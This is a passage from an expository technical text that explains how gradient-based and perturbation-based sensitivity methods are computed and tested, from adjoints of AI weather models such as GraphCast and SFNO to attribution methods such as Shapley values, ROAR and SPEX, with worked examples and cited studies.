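so the gradient of J with respect to the starting state is Mᵀ g_t. The transpose Mᵀ, which is M with its rows and columns swapped, is the *adjoint model*. A forecast of n steps has M = M_n … M₂ M₁, and transposing reverses the order:

g₀ = M₁ᵀ M₂ᵀ … M_nᵀ g_t

The computer works back from the last step to the first, multiplying a list of numbers by one step's matrix at a time. It therefore never has to build M, which for SFNO would have almost 6 × 10¹⁵ entries.

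Suppose three cells lie in a row and the wind blows from cell 1 towards cell 3. At each step, the new temperature of a cell is 0.8 times that of its upwind neighbour plus 0.2 times its own. If J is the temperature of cell 3 after two steps, its sensitivity to the final temperatures is 1 for cell 3 and 0 for the other cells. One step back, the sensitivity is 0.8 for cell 2 and 0.2 for cell 3. Two steps back, it is 0.64 for cell 1, 0.32 for cell 2 and 0.04 for cell 3. The sensitivity moves upwind as the calculation goes back in time, as meteorologists expect to see on a map.

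Running an adjoint doesn't take much computation, but writing its code takes a lot of work. Chrust, in *TL & AD Models for 4D-Var*, a training lecture at the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), puts the computation for the tangent linear model at about 1.5 times that for the ordinary model. Programmers usually had to write the adjoint by hand, which *Atmospheric Predictability from Deep-Learning Sensitivity Analysis* (2024) calls tedious and expensive, partly because they must decide how to treat processes that switch on and off. Hakim (2026) notes in *Using Adjoints of AI-based Weather Models to Study Predictability and Extreme Events* that only a limited set of conventional models ever had adjoints, whereas every AI weather model comes with one.

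### The same calculation for a learned model

A trained network is also a chain of steps, and backpropagation multiplies by the transposed matrix of each step in reverse order. A forecast of several days applies the network repeatedly, so backpropagation runs back through every application. The mathematics is the same as for a physical adjoint, and it also gives gradients with respect to the network's internal parts. The linear response function of the convection network was the full matrix M, which could be computed because the model was small.

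A network's sensitivities come from its own matrix rather than the physical model's. Training rewards accurate forecasts, which constrains these sensitivities only indirectly. Suppose the three cells always had equal temperatures in the training data. A network that copied the temperature of cell 3 would then make perfect forecasts, but its sensitivities would be 0, 0 and 1 instead of the correct 0.64, 0.32 and 0.04.

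Many real inputs vary together, so many different sets of slopes give nearly the same forecasts. Small, rapid wiggles in the learned function can also make slopes wrong. For example, adding 0.01 × sin(1000x) to y = x changes y by at most 0.01, but the slope, which should be 1 everywhere, now swings between −9 and 11.

### Four networks trained on the same convection

Real weather networks are hard to compare with a physical adjoint because the two models usually differ in variables, grids and physical processes, any of which could cause a discrepancy. Chen, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Sensitivity Fidelity Reveals Physical Dependencies Beyond Forecast Accuracy in Deep-Learning Earth-System Models*, avoided this problem by using a simple system in which the adjoint belongs to the same simulation that produced the training data.

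Chen and colleagues simulated Rayleigh–Bénard convection, in which a layer of fluid sits between a hot plate below and a cold plate above. Warm plumes rise and cold ones sink, so the fluid circulates in cells. The simulation was two-dimensional, on a grid of 128 × 64 points. With one temperature and two velocity components at each point, each state has 24,576 numbers. They used 50 simulations with different random starts for training and another 20 for testing.

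They trained four networks to predict the state one step ahead and produced longer forecasts by feeding each prediction back in. FNO (the Fourier Neural Operator) and its adaptive variant AFNO process the fields as combinations of waves. The Swin Transformer applies attention within small windows that shift from layer to layer. IFactFormer-RB applies attention along one axis of the grid at a time and repeatedly refines its result. All four used the same data, loss function and learning-rate schedule.

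The researchers measured forecast error as the size of the difference between forecast and truth, divided by the size of the truth. Over 100 steps, the average error stayed below about 0.12 for all four networks and below 0.06 for IFactFormer-RB. By this measure alone, the networks all forecast well, with moderate differences between them.

For the gradients, J was the average temperature of a small target region at step 20. Chen and colleagues computed its sensitivity to temperature and velocity at every earlier step, from each network and from the physical adjoint, and compared the two fields in two ways:

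relative error = ‖g_network − g_adjoint‖ / ‖g_adjoint‖

cosine similarity = (g_network · g_adjoint) / (‖g_network‖ ‖g_adjoint‖)

The cosine measures how well two patterns match, regardless of their overall size. It is 1 for the same pattern, 0 for unrelated ones and −1 for opposites. The network that copies cell 3 has a relative error of 1.67 and a cosine of 0.06, even though its forecasts are perfect.

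| Network | Rank by forecast accuracy | Mean relative error of gradient | Mean cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| IFactFormer-RB | 1 | about 0.6 | about 0.8 |
| Swin Transformer | 2 | close to 2 | about 0.3 |
| AFNO | 3 | about 1.4 | about 0.5 |
| FNO | 4 | close to 2 | about 0.3 |

A gradient of zero everywhere would have a relative error of exactly 1, so three of the four networks did worse on this measure than if they had shown no sensitivity to the starting state at all. Too large an amplitude is only part of the problem, because a field with a cosine of 0.3 would still have a relative error of √(1 − 0.3²), or about 0.95, after the best possible rescaling.

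In the example Chen and colleagues plot, the physical adjoint's temperature sensitivity at early times forms a long band away from the target region, along the side of a convective structure that later enters that region. IFactFormer-RB reproduces the band. The Swin Transformer instead produces patches of mixed sign that are much too strong near the target and nearly absent along the rest of the path, even though its forecasts over these 20 steps were almost as accurate as IFactFormer-RB's. The networks differed in the same way for other target regions and longer lead times.

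The most accurate of the four networks also had the best gradients, and four networks are too few to estimate how often the two go together, so the results do not show that accuracy and good gradients are unrelated. The experiment also did not establish why the gradients differ. Chen and colleagues suspect that the wave-based networks lose localized pathways and that the shifting windows fragment the response, but they call these hypotheses and write that testing them would require controlled ablations.

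The problem also occurs in models with few inputs. Higgs, Jones and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression*, trained a small network on the Lorenz-63 system, three equations that are the standard example of chaos. The network explained 99.99% of the variance in its test data. They compared its sensitivities with reference values computed directly from the equations and found that the two could differ most where the network's forecasts were best.

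### Correct gradients of an incorrect response

A network whose gradients match the adjoint poorly might still respond correctly to changes of realistic size. To test this, Chen and colleagues applied finite perturbations to the starting state, ran them through both the physical simulation and each network, and compared the responses with what the gradients predicted.

In the physical simulation, the adjoint predicted the response well except for the largest perturbations, so the true response is close to linear over most of the range. Each network's gradient also closely predicted that network's response. But the networks' responses differed from the simulation's by much more than nonlinearity could explain. IFactFormer-RB was the closest to the simulation at every size of perturbation, followed by AFNO, FNO and the Swin Transformer.

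The gradient was therefore a very good proxy for perturbing the network. Perturbing the Swin Transformer's inputs one at a time would have taken far more computation and produced the same wrong sensitivities. The fault was in what the network had learned, and no test that runs only the network could have exposed it.

Sensitivities also matter for estimating the uncertainty of a forecast. Forecasters do this by starting many runs from slightly different states and measuring how far the runs spread. If a network's sensitivities are wrong, that spread will be wrong even if each single forecast is accurate.

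### El Niño, where no reference exists

Most networks of practical interest have no matched adjoint. Chen and colleagues studied one such network, CTEFNet, which forecasts El Niño, the irregular warming of the tropical Pacific. It takes in 12 months of nine ocean and atmosphere fields, roughly 2.3 million numbers, and predicts the Niño 3.4 index, a measure of sea-surface temperature in the equatorial Pacific, for the next 24 months. Its forecasts are useful up to 20 months ahead. The researchers had no reference to compare the gradients with, so they collected three kinds of indirect evidence.

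To test robustness, the researchers averaged the gradients over 11 El Niño events between 1980 and 2021 and kept only the grid points where the average differed from zero at the 5% significance level. The main patterns remained when they left out each of the strongest events (1982–83, 1997–98 and 2015–16) in turn. For La Niña, the opposite phase, the patterns had roughly the opposite sign.

They also repeated the finite-perturbation check by changing sea-surface temperature and wind together in the eastern Pacific, the tropical North Atlantic and the Indian Ocean, following patterns from real events. The predicted index changed by about as much as the gradient implied.

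The last kind of evidence was agreement with known physics. From about nine months ahead, the forecast index rises with warmer water in the eastern Pacific and with westerly wind over the tropical Pacific. This fits the Bjerknes feedback, in which warm water in the east weakens the trade winds and the weaker winds let more warm water flow east. In the network, cooler water in the tropical North Atlantic also favours El Niño, and oceanographers have described a mechanism for that.

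These three kinds of evidence differ in strength. All four convection networks passed the finite-perturbation check, including the two with a cosine of 0.3, so passing is almost no evidence that the sensitivities are physically right. The gradients could also be robust across events and still be wrong, because all 11 come from the same network, and a false dependence learned in training would probably appear in every one. Agreement with physics is the only evidence from outside the network. It is encouraging, especially for the remote oceans, but Atlantic cooling could be a statistical sign of a coming El Niño and the gradient could still give the wrong strength for its causal effect. Chen and colleagues describe the result as consistency with established dynamics rather than direct validation.

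### A storm that the network got mostly right

Cyclone Xynthia killed more than 50 people in western Europe in February 2010. Baño-Medina and colleagues backpropagated through six of SFNO's six-hour steps to find which features of the starting state most affected the storm's winds over the Bay of Biscay 36 hours later. An earlier study had done the same analysis with the adjoint of COAMPS, a physical model.

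Both models were sensitive to a narrow filament of moist air, about 40 km wide, inside an atmospheric river (a long band of water vapour) west of Portugal. The wind sensitivities had the same S-shape in both, but SFNO's patterns were blurrier and had lower peaks. SFNO also depended very heavily on geopotential, a measure of the height of pressure surfaces. It showed a sensitivity high in the atmosphere for which the researchers know of no physical reason.

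They then used the gradient to build a perturbation, scaled it to typical measurement errors of up to 1 m/s and 1 °C, and added it to the starting state. The kinetic energy of the wind over the bay rose by up to 70 m²/s², and subtracting the perturbation lowered it by up to the same amount. Moving the perturbation 20° west, into an area of low sensitivity, had almost no effect. This control shows that the perturbation's location matters, not just its size.

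Baño-Medina and colleagues call their comparison "purely qualitative". The two models had different variables, grids and starting data, so the researchers compared the maps by eye and did not compute a cosine similarity. The comparison also covers only one storm, which was in the network's training data, though they argue that it made up too little of the data to matter.

### GraphCast and NeuralGCM against a conventional model

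Tian, Holdaway and Kleist (2024), in *Exploring the Use of Machine Learning Weather Models in Data Assimilation*, were much less impressed by two other forecasting models. Google DeepMind's GraphCast is entirely a neural network, while NeuralGCM is a hybrid that uses learned networks only for processes such as clouds. They compared both with MPAS-A, a conventional model, over six hours.

In the first test, the wind was changed at one spot in the core of a jet stream. The disturbance travelled downstream in both GraphCast and MPAS-A, but over different distances. Six hours later, GraphCast also had a strong response at the exact original spot, although a 50 m/s jet carries air more than 1,000 km in that time. MPAS-A had no response there.

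Gradients traced back from the temperature at one point showed that GraphCast was sensitive to temperature only at that point, not upstream. Its wind sensitivities were similar to those of MPAS-A but noisier. Its humidity sensitivities were about ten times too large, with strong signals above the 250 hPa level that MPAS-A didn't have. NeuralGCM did better and had recognizable upstream patterns, probably because it computes air flow with conventional equations. However, its sensitivities were noisy at various heights.

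Programming errors can't explain this. Tian and colleagues checked that GraphCast's tangent linear model predicted the effect of small finite changes. They also checked that its adjoint was the exact transpose of the tangent linear model, and the two sides of that test agreed to 15 digits. As with the convection networks, the model's response was physically wrong even though its gradients were computed correctly.

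However, the reference, the adjoint of MPAS-A, covers only the air flow and leaves out clouds, convection and radiation. Humidity affects temperature largely by condensing and releasing heat, so a reference without condensation should show too little sensitivity to humidity. This omission may explain some of the tenfold excess, but it less easily explains why the response stays in place.

Slivinski, Whitaker and colleagues (2024), in *Assimilating Observed Surface Pressure into ML Weather Prediction Models*, reached a similar result without gradients. They made two sets of 80 forecasts that differed only in whether the starting states took account of one pressure observation in the North Pacific. After six hours, a conventional model that included clouds and convection showed a gravity wave (a ripple in the air) spreading from the location. SFNO showed a weak wave and GraphCast showed none.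 Near the observation, the horizontal patterns were similar in all three models, but the disturbance in SFNO and GraphCast was too strong and reached too high.

### Where the comparisons agree

The findings on SFNO and GraphCast overlap, although the verdicts sound contradictory. For both models, much of the horizontal pattern was plausible, but the vertical structure was worse, with unexplained signals in the upper atmosphere. The convection network of Brenowitz and Bretherton also had its false sensitivity in the upper atmosphere.

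The two studies disagree about the size of the sensitivities. SFNO's peaks were too low, and GraphCast's humidity sensitivities were too high. Apart from the different networks, at least three things could explain this. First, Tian and colleagues looked at six hours and Baño-Medina and colleagues at 36. The results of Slivinski and colleagues suggest that lead time matters, since SFNO itself looked poor at six hours. Second, a single point is a harder test than an average over a bay, which smooths out noise. Third, the COAMPS adjoint includes cloud processes, so it was a fairer reference for moisture.

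*Machine Learning Forecast Sensitivity*, a workshop talk by Doyle and Lloveras (2026), provides the best evidence that Xynthia wasn't a lucky choice. It reported a correlation of more than 0.7 between machine-learned and conventional adjoints in over 100 cases, for forecasts of about 48 hours. This is close to IFactFormer-RB's score and far better than the Swin Transformer's. The slides don't describe how the cases were selected or which variables the correlation covers.

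### Sensitivities learned from observations alone

Most AI weather models are trained on reanalyses, reconstructions of past weather produced with the help of a physical model. ECMWF's GraphDOP is trained only on observations, such as those from satellites and weather stations, so any physics in its gradients must come from the data or the network's design.

In *Using Data Assimilation Tools to Dissect GraphDOP*, Laloyaux, Alexe and colleagues (2025) computed how GraphDOP's 12-hour temperature forecast for Kerguelen, a remote island in the southern Indian Ocean, depends on satellite measurements of the surrounding air. The sensitivities were small early in training, but after 50,000 steps they formed a clear pattern, strongest west of the island, where the prevailing wind comes from. For a storm that hit Ireland in November 2022, the sensitivities of the 24-hour pressure forecast were slightly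 west of Ireland, near the storm's position at the time. For the 48-hour and 72-hour forecasts, they were further west, around the low-pressure systems.

This is good evidence that the network learned roughly where weather comes from. It's weaker evidence that the sensitivities themselves are accurate, because these examples had no physical adjoint to compare them with. In the convection test, AFNO also found approximately the right region, but its mean cosine was only 0.5. Laloyaux and colleagues describe their comparison between GraphDOP's internal workings and physical dynamics as "arguably speculations".

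### Large perturbations and long forecasts

A gradient predicts the effect of a perturbation δ only to first order:

J(x₀ + δ) = J(x₀) + g₀ · δ + terms in δ² and higher

The δ² terms don't change sign when δ does, so it's useful to run a perturbation with both signs, as in the Xynthia experiment. The near-symmetrical responses show that the δ² terms were small, so the gradient was a fair guide for changes of about 1 °C over 36 hours.

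Switches are a separate problem, and physical models have many of them. *WRF-JAX v1.1.28* (2026), which presents a regional weather model built for backpropagation, notes that the gradient follows only the active branch, while the effect of a finite change depends on how large the change is. The cap in y = min(1, x1 + x2) is this kind of switch.

Gradients become less reliable at longer lead times because disturbances grow. A disturbance that doubles every two days is 32 times as large after ten days. By the gradient's linear estimate, a starting change of 1 °C would then produce a change of 32 °C, which is unrealistic, so the estimate must fail before then. For this reason, meteorologists rarely use physical adjoints for forecasts longer than a few days.

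Backpropagation through an AI model and a physical adjoint both follow a full nonlinear forecast, and both give the slope at one point. It is therefore misleading to argue, as Baño-Medina and colleagues do, that gradients from AI models escape the limits of a physical adjoint because backpropagation doesn't assume linear growth. Taking a small step along the gradient, recomputing it and repeating does help. Doyle and Lloveras do this with GraphCast, and they consider its gradients valid for ten days or more.

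The gradients of AI weather models stay useful for so long partly because the models are smoother than the atmosphere. In physical models, very small disturbances grow by orders of magnitude within a day or two, which is the butterfly effect. Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past*, found that AI weather models lack this fast growth, although they respond to large disturbances much as physical models do. They trace the difference to training data that leave out small and fast motions. In a simplified system, a network trained on such data had an error growth rate about one-eighth of the true rate.

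In earlier work, Vonich and Hakim used GraphCast's gradients to adjust the starting state until the forecast matched what later happened. This cut GraphCast's ten-day forecast error by 86% on average over 732 starting dates. *Distinguishing Initial-Condition and Model Error Using Machine-Learning Weather Models* (Vonich and Hakim, 2026) reports that the same starting states reduced the error by 21% at best in Pangu-Weather, a network from Huawei. If the adjustments had only corrected errors in the measured state of the atmosphere, they should have helped other models about as much as GraphCast, so a large part of the adjustment probably compensated for GraphCast's own faults.

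To fix this, they accepted a change to the starting state only if it improved the forecasts of both GraphCast and Pangu-Weather, and they made the remaining corrections in GraphCast's weights. The gap between the two networks' improvements shrank from 64% to 10%. Checking any long-range gradient against a second model is a sensible precaution, though these two were trained on the same reanalysis and may share some of its errors.

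## Hiding parts of an image or a prompt

Words can't be changed by small amounts the way a temperature reading can. To find out which words in a prompt or regions of an image a model relies on, people usually hide some of them and run the model again.

Researchers also need a number to compare between runs. For a classifier, this can be its score for one class. For a model that writes text, they often take its answer to the full prompt and measure the probability the model gives that answer once some words are hidden.

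Comparing generated answers is harder because language models usually choose words partly at random, so two runs of the same prompt can differ. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2024), in *Quantifying perturbation impacts for large language models*, therefore sample several answers to the original prompt and several to the changed one. They measure how similar the original answers are to one another and to the new answers, then estimate how often chance alone would produce such a large difference between the two sets of similarities. Each answer appears in many pairs, so the similarities aren't independent and the result may seem more certain than it is.

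### Occlusion and Shapley values

*Occlusion* hides one part at a time, for example by moving a grey square across a picture, and scores each part by how much the output drops. Like other one-at-a-time tests, it takes n + 1 runs for n parts and can score both copies of a repeated fact as zero.

It can also count the same effect several times. Kang, Butler and colleagues (2025), in *SPEX*, use the sentence "Her acting never fails to impress" as an example for a model that rates how positive a review is. Suppose we hide only "never", "fails" and "impress", and the model gives these made-up scores:

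| Visible words | Score |
|---|---|
| none of the three | 0 |
| never | −1 |
| fails | −2 |
| impress | 3 |
| never, fails | 2 |
| never, impress | −2 |
| fails, impress | −2 |
| all three | 4 |

Hiding "never" or "fails" alone from the full sentence lowers the score by 6, and hiding "impress" alone lowers it by 2. These drops add up to 14, although the three words together raise the score by only 4.

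Shapley values, used earlier for the brain regions of stroke patients, avoid the double counting by averaging over every order of adding the parts. If v(S) is the score when the set S is visible, the value of part i is

φ_i = Σ over all S without i of [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S with i) − v(S) ]

The factor with the factorials is the share of orders in which exactly the parts in S come before i. With three parts, it is 1/3 when S is empty, 1/6 when S has one member and 1/3 when it has two. For "never" this gives

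φ = 1/3 × (−1 − 0) + 1/6 × (2 + 2) + 1/6 × (−2 − 3) + 1/3 × (4 + 2) = 1.5

The same calculation gives 1 for "fails" and 1.5 for "impress". The three values sum to 4, the total change, as Shapley values always do. But "fails" gets a positive value even though it lowers the score by 2 on its own. It raises the score only when "never" is also present, and one number per word can't show that.

Computing exact Shapley values for n words requires scoring every subset of them, which takes 2^n runs. That is 8 runs for three words, 1,048,576 for 20, and about 10^301 for a 1,000-word prompt.

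### LIME and KernelSHAP

Two methods from 2016 and 2017, LIME and KernelSHAP, made this kind of scoring practical by running only a sample of the subsets. Both fit a linear formula to the results:

score ≈ a₀ + a₁m₁ + a₂m₂ + … + a_n m_n

Here m_i is 1 if part i is visible and 0 if it is hidden, and a_i is used as the part's score. The methods differ mainly in how they weight each run. LIME gives more weight to runs with little hidden, because it is meant to describe the model near the original input, and it shrinks small coefficients to zero. KernelSHAP gives more weight to runs with almost everything visible or almost everything hidden, which makes the coefficients approximate the Shapley values.

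The formula has no terms for combinations, so both methods spread the effect of "never fails" over two separate words.

### Strange inputs

A more basic problem with all these methods is that they can produce inputs unlike anything in the training data, such as a photograph with a grey square in it or a sentence with half its words missing. When the output changes, the hidden part may have been important, or the model may handle strange inputs badly. The sea-ice solver's failure when its network received a velocity of zero was ambiguous in the same way.

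Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018), in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, measured this effect in ResNet-50, a standard image classifier. It correctly classified 76.68% of test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels with an average colour, accuracy fell to 0.5%. New networks trained on images degraded in the same way reached 63.53%. So the remaining pixels still contained most of the information needed to classify the images, and the original network failed largely because it had never learned to handle such images.

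### Removing pixels and retraining

The researchers' remedy was to retrain the network every time, a procedure they called ROAR, for "remove and retrain". An explanation method ranks the pixels of every training and test image by importance. The researchers replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% with the average colour, train a network from scratch on the altered images, and measure its accuracy. If the ranking is good, this should remove the useful pixels and accuracy should drop sharply.

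They tested 18 explanation methods on three image collections, and also ran the reverse test, which keeps the top pixels. This took 540 altered datasets, with five networks trained on each, or 2,700 training runs. For comparison, they ranked pixels at random and with an edge detector, neither of which uses the network.

The plain gradient, Guided Backprop and Integrated Gradients, all popular methods, did worse than the random ranking on all three collections at every level of removal. Guided Backprop is a gradient that discards negative values on the way back through the network. Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies it by the difference between the two images. Averaging each method over 15 noisy copies of the image, a technique called SmoothGrad, did not help. But squaring the 15 results before averaging them,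 or taking their variance, gave rankings far better than random.

### The retrained network is a different network

*Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) objects that ROAR measures the accuracy of a retrained network, so its results might not hold for the original. *GANMEX* (2020) similarly describes ROAR as more of an indicator of which features matter in the dataset. Hooker and colleagues had acknowledged the difference between the two networks. They argued that if accuracy drops after retraining, the removed inputs were very likely informative to the original model too. If it doesn't drop, the inputs were either uninformative or redundant.

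Hooker and colleagues compared results with and without retraining on generated data with 16 features. Only four features contained information about the answer, but all 16 shared a common source of noise. They removed the 12 uninformative features first, which they regarded as the worst possible ranking. The accuracy of a linear model fell quickly without retraining, but with retraining it held until they began removing the informative features. They took this as evidence that retraining gives the correct result.

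But a linear model fitted to such data uses the uninformative features to estimate the shared noise and subtract it, so the test without retraining correctly showed that those features mattered to the original model. The retrained model could do without them because the four informative features contain the same noise in different proportions, so it could cancel the noise using those four alone. Retraining is therefore suitable for deciding which measurements to collect, while debugging a model already in use calls for the test without retraining.

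Retraining also doesn't solve the problem of redundant inputs. In the function y = min(1, x1 + x2), if the two inputs are always equal, a model retrained without x2 can predict y perfectly from x1, and vice versa, so ROAR would measure no drop in accuracy from removing either input alone.

### Why good rankings can fail the test

Later researchers found several reasons why ROAR can penalise a good ranking or reward a bad one. One is that the shape of the removed region can reveal what was in it. If a method removes exactly the pixels of a bird, a retrained network can recognise the bird from the outline of the hole. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes this problem and a fix called ROAD, which fills each hole with a noisy blend of the surrounding pixels so that its shape is harder to detect.

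ROAR also favours blurry importance maps, a bias that *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) found in ROAD as well. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already tested this directly. Its method did slightly worse than two methods with smoother maps, and smoothing its maps closed the gap. A likely reason is that removing scattered pixels leaves neighbours that contain nearly the same information, while removing a whole patch does not. This may also partly explain why the squared methods did well, since Hooker and colleagues noticed that these tended to remove whole objects.

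Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced the worse-than-random result and traced much of it to the sign of the scores. Suppose cats and dogs both have fur, but fur is stronger evidence for a dog. In a picture of a cat, the fur gets a negative score, because it lowers the probability of "cat" relative to "dog". ROAR removes the highest-scoring parts of each image first, so it removes the fur from the dog pictures, where its score is high and positive, and leaves it in the cat pictures. The retrained network can then learn that fur means cat, and its accuracy stays high.

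This explanation fits one of the 2018 results. Squaring a score removes its sign, and Hooker and colleagues found that squaring alone raised the three base methods from below random to slightly above it. The much larger gains from combining squaring with averaging must have another cause.

Cai and colleagues propose keeping the highest-scoring pixels instead of removing them, and retraining only the network's final layer. With 10% of the data and 10% of the training passes, this is about 100 times faster than full retraining. The retrained model also stays closer to the original, because all the other layers keep their weights. In their small tests, Integrated Gradients now ranked first, as they expected from theory.

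Agreement with that expectation only weakly supports the new test, because this reasoning assumes that the theory is right about which method is best. Hooker and colleagues had also tried keeping pixels and found that it barely distinguished the methods. In a larger test on the Swin Transformer, Integrated Gradients did no better than random. Cai and colleagues suggest that effects may cancel along the straight path that Integrated Gradients uses. For example, with f = (x1 − x2)², both slopes are zero along the path from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Both inputs therefore score zero, although changing either one alone would change the output.

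The claim that popular explanations are worse than guessing thus depends heavily on how the test treats signs, holes and smoothness. The more basic finding, that a drop in accuracy without retraining can come mostly from strange inputs, has held up.

### Scrambling the weights

Another check takes much less compute because it needs no retraining. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back to the input, and recomputed the importance map at each stage. If the map stays the same while the network loses everything it learned, it can't be explaining what the network learned. In a second test, they trained a network on randomly shuffled labels until it had memorised over 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a normally trained network.

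The plain gradient and GradCAM, which uses gradients at the last convolutional layer, both changed substantially in the two tests. Guided Backprop, alone or combined with GradCAM, hardly changed when the weights were randomised, and its maps looked much like the output of an edge detector.

The bird was still visible in the Integrated Gradients map after many layers had been randomized, and the ranking of pixels by absolute score stayed similar to the original. But the ranking by signed score lost all correlation with the original almost as soon as the top layers were randomized. Integrated Gradients multiplies the gradient by the difference between the photograph and a blank image, so the bird's shape in the map comes partly from the photograph.

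This complicates any repair of ROAR that ignores the signs of the scores. If a trained network and a scrambled one produce similar rankings by absolute score, such a ranking may do well because of the image rather than anything the network learned.

The randomisation test can only rule out methods. A map that changes with the weights may still be wrong, and the plain gradient passed this test but did worse than random in ROAR. The test is still worth running because it takes little computation and a clear failure is strong evidence against a method.

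### Searching for combinations with SPEX

None of these checks helps with "never fails", where the effect comes from the two words together. A text of 1,000 words has about 500,000 pairs and 166 million triples. SPEX, a method by Kang and colleagues, avoids testing them all by assuming that only a few combinations have a large effect.

It starts by rewriting the scores as a sum with one term for every set T of words:

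f(S) = Σ over all T of F(T) × (−1)^(number of words in both S and T)

S is the set of visible words, and the F(T) are the function's *Fourier coefficients*. For y = min(1, x1 + x2), the constant term is 3/4, and the coefficients for x1, x2 and the pair are all −1/4. The square of each −1/4 coefficient is a third of the variance, which matches the Sobol indices for x1, x2 and their interaction.

With n words there are 2^n coefficients, but if only a hundred or so are large, SPEX can find them in four steps.

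1. It runs the model on 256 carefully chosen patterns of hidden words. A short calculation turns the 256 outputs into 256 bins, each containing the sum of many coefficients. Because few coefficients are large, many bins contain only one large coefficient.
2. It repeats the 256 runs with a fixed set of words switched, so that visible words become hidden and hidden ones visible. A coefficient changes sign if its set T contains an odd number of the switched words. If the bin's large coefficient belongs to {never, fails}, switching "never" alone changes the sign and switching "impress" alone doesn't.
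3. After several such repeats, the pattern of signs identifies the set. SPEX chooses the switched words using an error-correcting code, of the kind that lets a receiver recover a message from a noisy radio signal. For a text of about 1,000 to 2,000 words, 55 repeats are enough to identify sets of up to five words, provided the signs contain few errors.
4. It does all this for three different groupings into bins. Once it has identified a coefficient, it subtracts it from the bins in all three, which may leave another coefficient alone in its bin, and the search continues.

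The longest texts therefore take 3 × 256 × 56 = 43,008 runs. Texts of 12 to 36 words take 21,504, but for texts of 14 words or fewer, running every possible subset takes less computation.

To measure accuracy, Kang and colleagues hid random sets of words and compared the model's real score with the score each method predicted. They report R², which is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for anything worse.

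| Text | SPEX | LIME | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 8–15 words | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.62 |
| Film reviews, 256–511 words | 0.76 | 0.62 | −6.77 |
| Film reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | 0.71 | 0.59 | −17.31 |
| Wikipedia questions, 64–127 sentences | 0.63 | 0.53 | −0.31 |
| Questions on a passage, 256–511 words | 0.48 | 0.43 | −5.29 |

The comparison is unfair to KernelSHAP, because Shapley values divide up the score of the full text and aren't meant to predict scores for random subsets. LIME is the better baseline, and SPEX has a moderate lead over it. Much of that lead comes from accounting for pairs of words. For reviews of 32 to 63 words, where listing all pairs is still feasible, a regression on single words and pairs reached 0.90, compared with 0.93 for SPEX and 0.67 for LIME.

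Kang and colleagues also used SPEX on a modified trolley problem that language models often get wrong. The trolley is heading away from the five people, so nobody needs to pull the lever. GPT-4o mini answered incorrectly 92.1% of the time. SPEX found a harmful four-way interaction between the two occurrences of "trolley" and the words "pulling" and "lever", which suggests that the model was responding to the familiar version of the problem.

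For a smaller model, Llama 3.2 3B, SPEX gave negative scores to many words in the prompt's last sentence, a remark that pulling the lever might strain a muscle. Deleting that sentence raised the model's accuracy from 11.8% to 20.8%. This is good evidence for the finding because the shortened prompt is ordinary English, so the objection about strange inputs doesn't apply.

### Fewer runs with ProxySPEX

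Tens of thousands of runs per prompt is still too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reached the same accuracy with about a tenth as many runs by also assuming that when a set of words has a large coefficient, smaller sets within it usually do too, such as the pairs within a set of three.

They checked this on 20 inputs from each of two tasks. They dropped one word at a time from the largest interactions and found that the smaller set was also among the largest more than 80% of the time. However, they measured this on functions that SPEX had already recovered with an R² above 0.9, so the evidence comes from cases where the original assumption held well.

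ProxySPEX runs the model on random subsets of the input and trains *gradient-boosted trees* to predict the scores. A decision tree is a series of yes-or-no questions, such as whether word 3 is visible. Boosting adds many small trees, each fitted to the error left by the earlier ones. Trees suit nested interactions because they can capture an interaction between two words by splitting on one and then the other.

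The trees then give the Fourier coefficients without running the language model again. If a tree predicts v₀ when a word is hidden and v₁ when it is visible, the constant term is (v₀ + v₁)/2 and the word's coefficient is (v₀ − v₁)/2. Applying this rule from the leaves back to the root gives the coefficients of the whole tree. About 200 coefficients matched the accuracy of the full set.

In their tests, Butler and colleagues used between 2 and 8 times n log₂ n runs for n parts, or about 1,300 to 5,300 runs for 100 parts. They estimate that SPEX needs about 20,000. Averaged over the tasks, ProxySPEX predicted the model's outputs roughly 15% to 25% better than a linear formula.

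The parts can be components of the model as well as words. Butler and colleagues also switched off random subsets of the 96 attention heads in three layers of Llama-3.1-8B. Testing 5,000 subsets took about two and a half hours on one graphics processor. With the same number of heads left on, the model answered more new questions correctly when the heads were selected using ProxySPEX than when they were selected using a linear formula.

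### When the assumptions fail

Kang and colleagues state that SPEX can fail when many coefficients are large. ProxySPEX can fail even when only a few are. Butler and colleagues built artificial functions from ten random five-way interactions with no smaller interactions inside them, and ProxySPEX's trees did badly on them. Hiding any one of the five parts makes no difference on average, so a tree has no useful first split.

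Redundancy makes one-at-a-time tests fail, and it is also a problem for SPEX. Suppose a prompt contains the same fact ten times and the model needs to see it once. The output is then min(1, x1 + … + x10), where each x is 1 if that copy is visible and 0 if it is hidden. Apart from the constant, this function has 1,023 Fourier coefficients, all of size 1/1,024. None stands out for SPEX to find, although a person could describe the function in one sentence. Random subsets make this worse, because only one in 1,024 hides all ten copies, so the output would change in about five of 5,000 runs.

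The strange-input objection applies more strongly to these methods than to occlusion. A random subset hides about half the words, so SPEX and ProxySPEX describe how a model responds to badly damaged text, and R² measures their accuracy on the same kind of text. A high R² therefore doesn't guarantee that an interaction matters when the model reads the full prompt. Deleting the sentence from the trolley puzzle is a useful example of how to check whether an interaction matters.

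### Predicting combined distortions with TestifAI

Distorting the whole input with realistic effects, such as blur, glare or typing errors, avoids implausible gaps. However, a network that copes with fog and motion blur separately may fail when they occur together. *TESTIFAI* (Arif, Botoeva and Hartung, 2026) uses tests of one or two distortions to estimate the effect of combining three or four.

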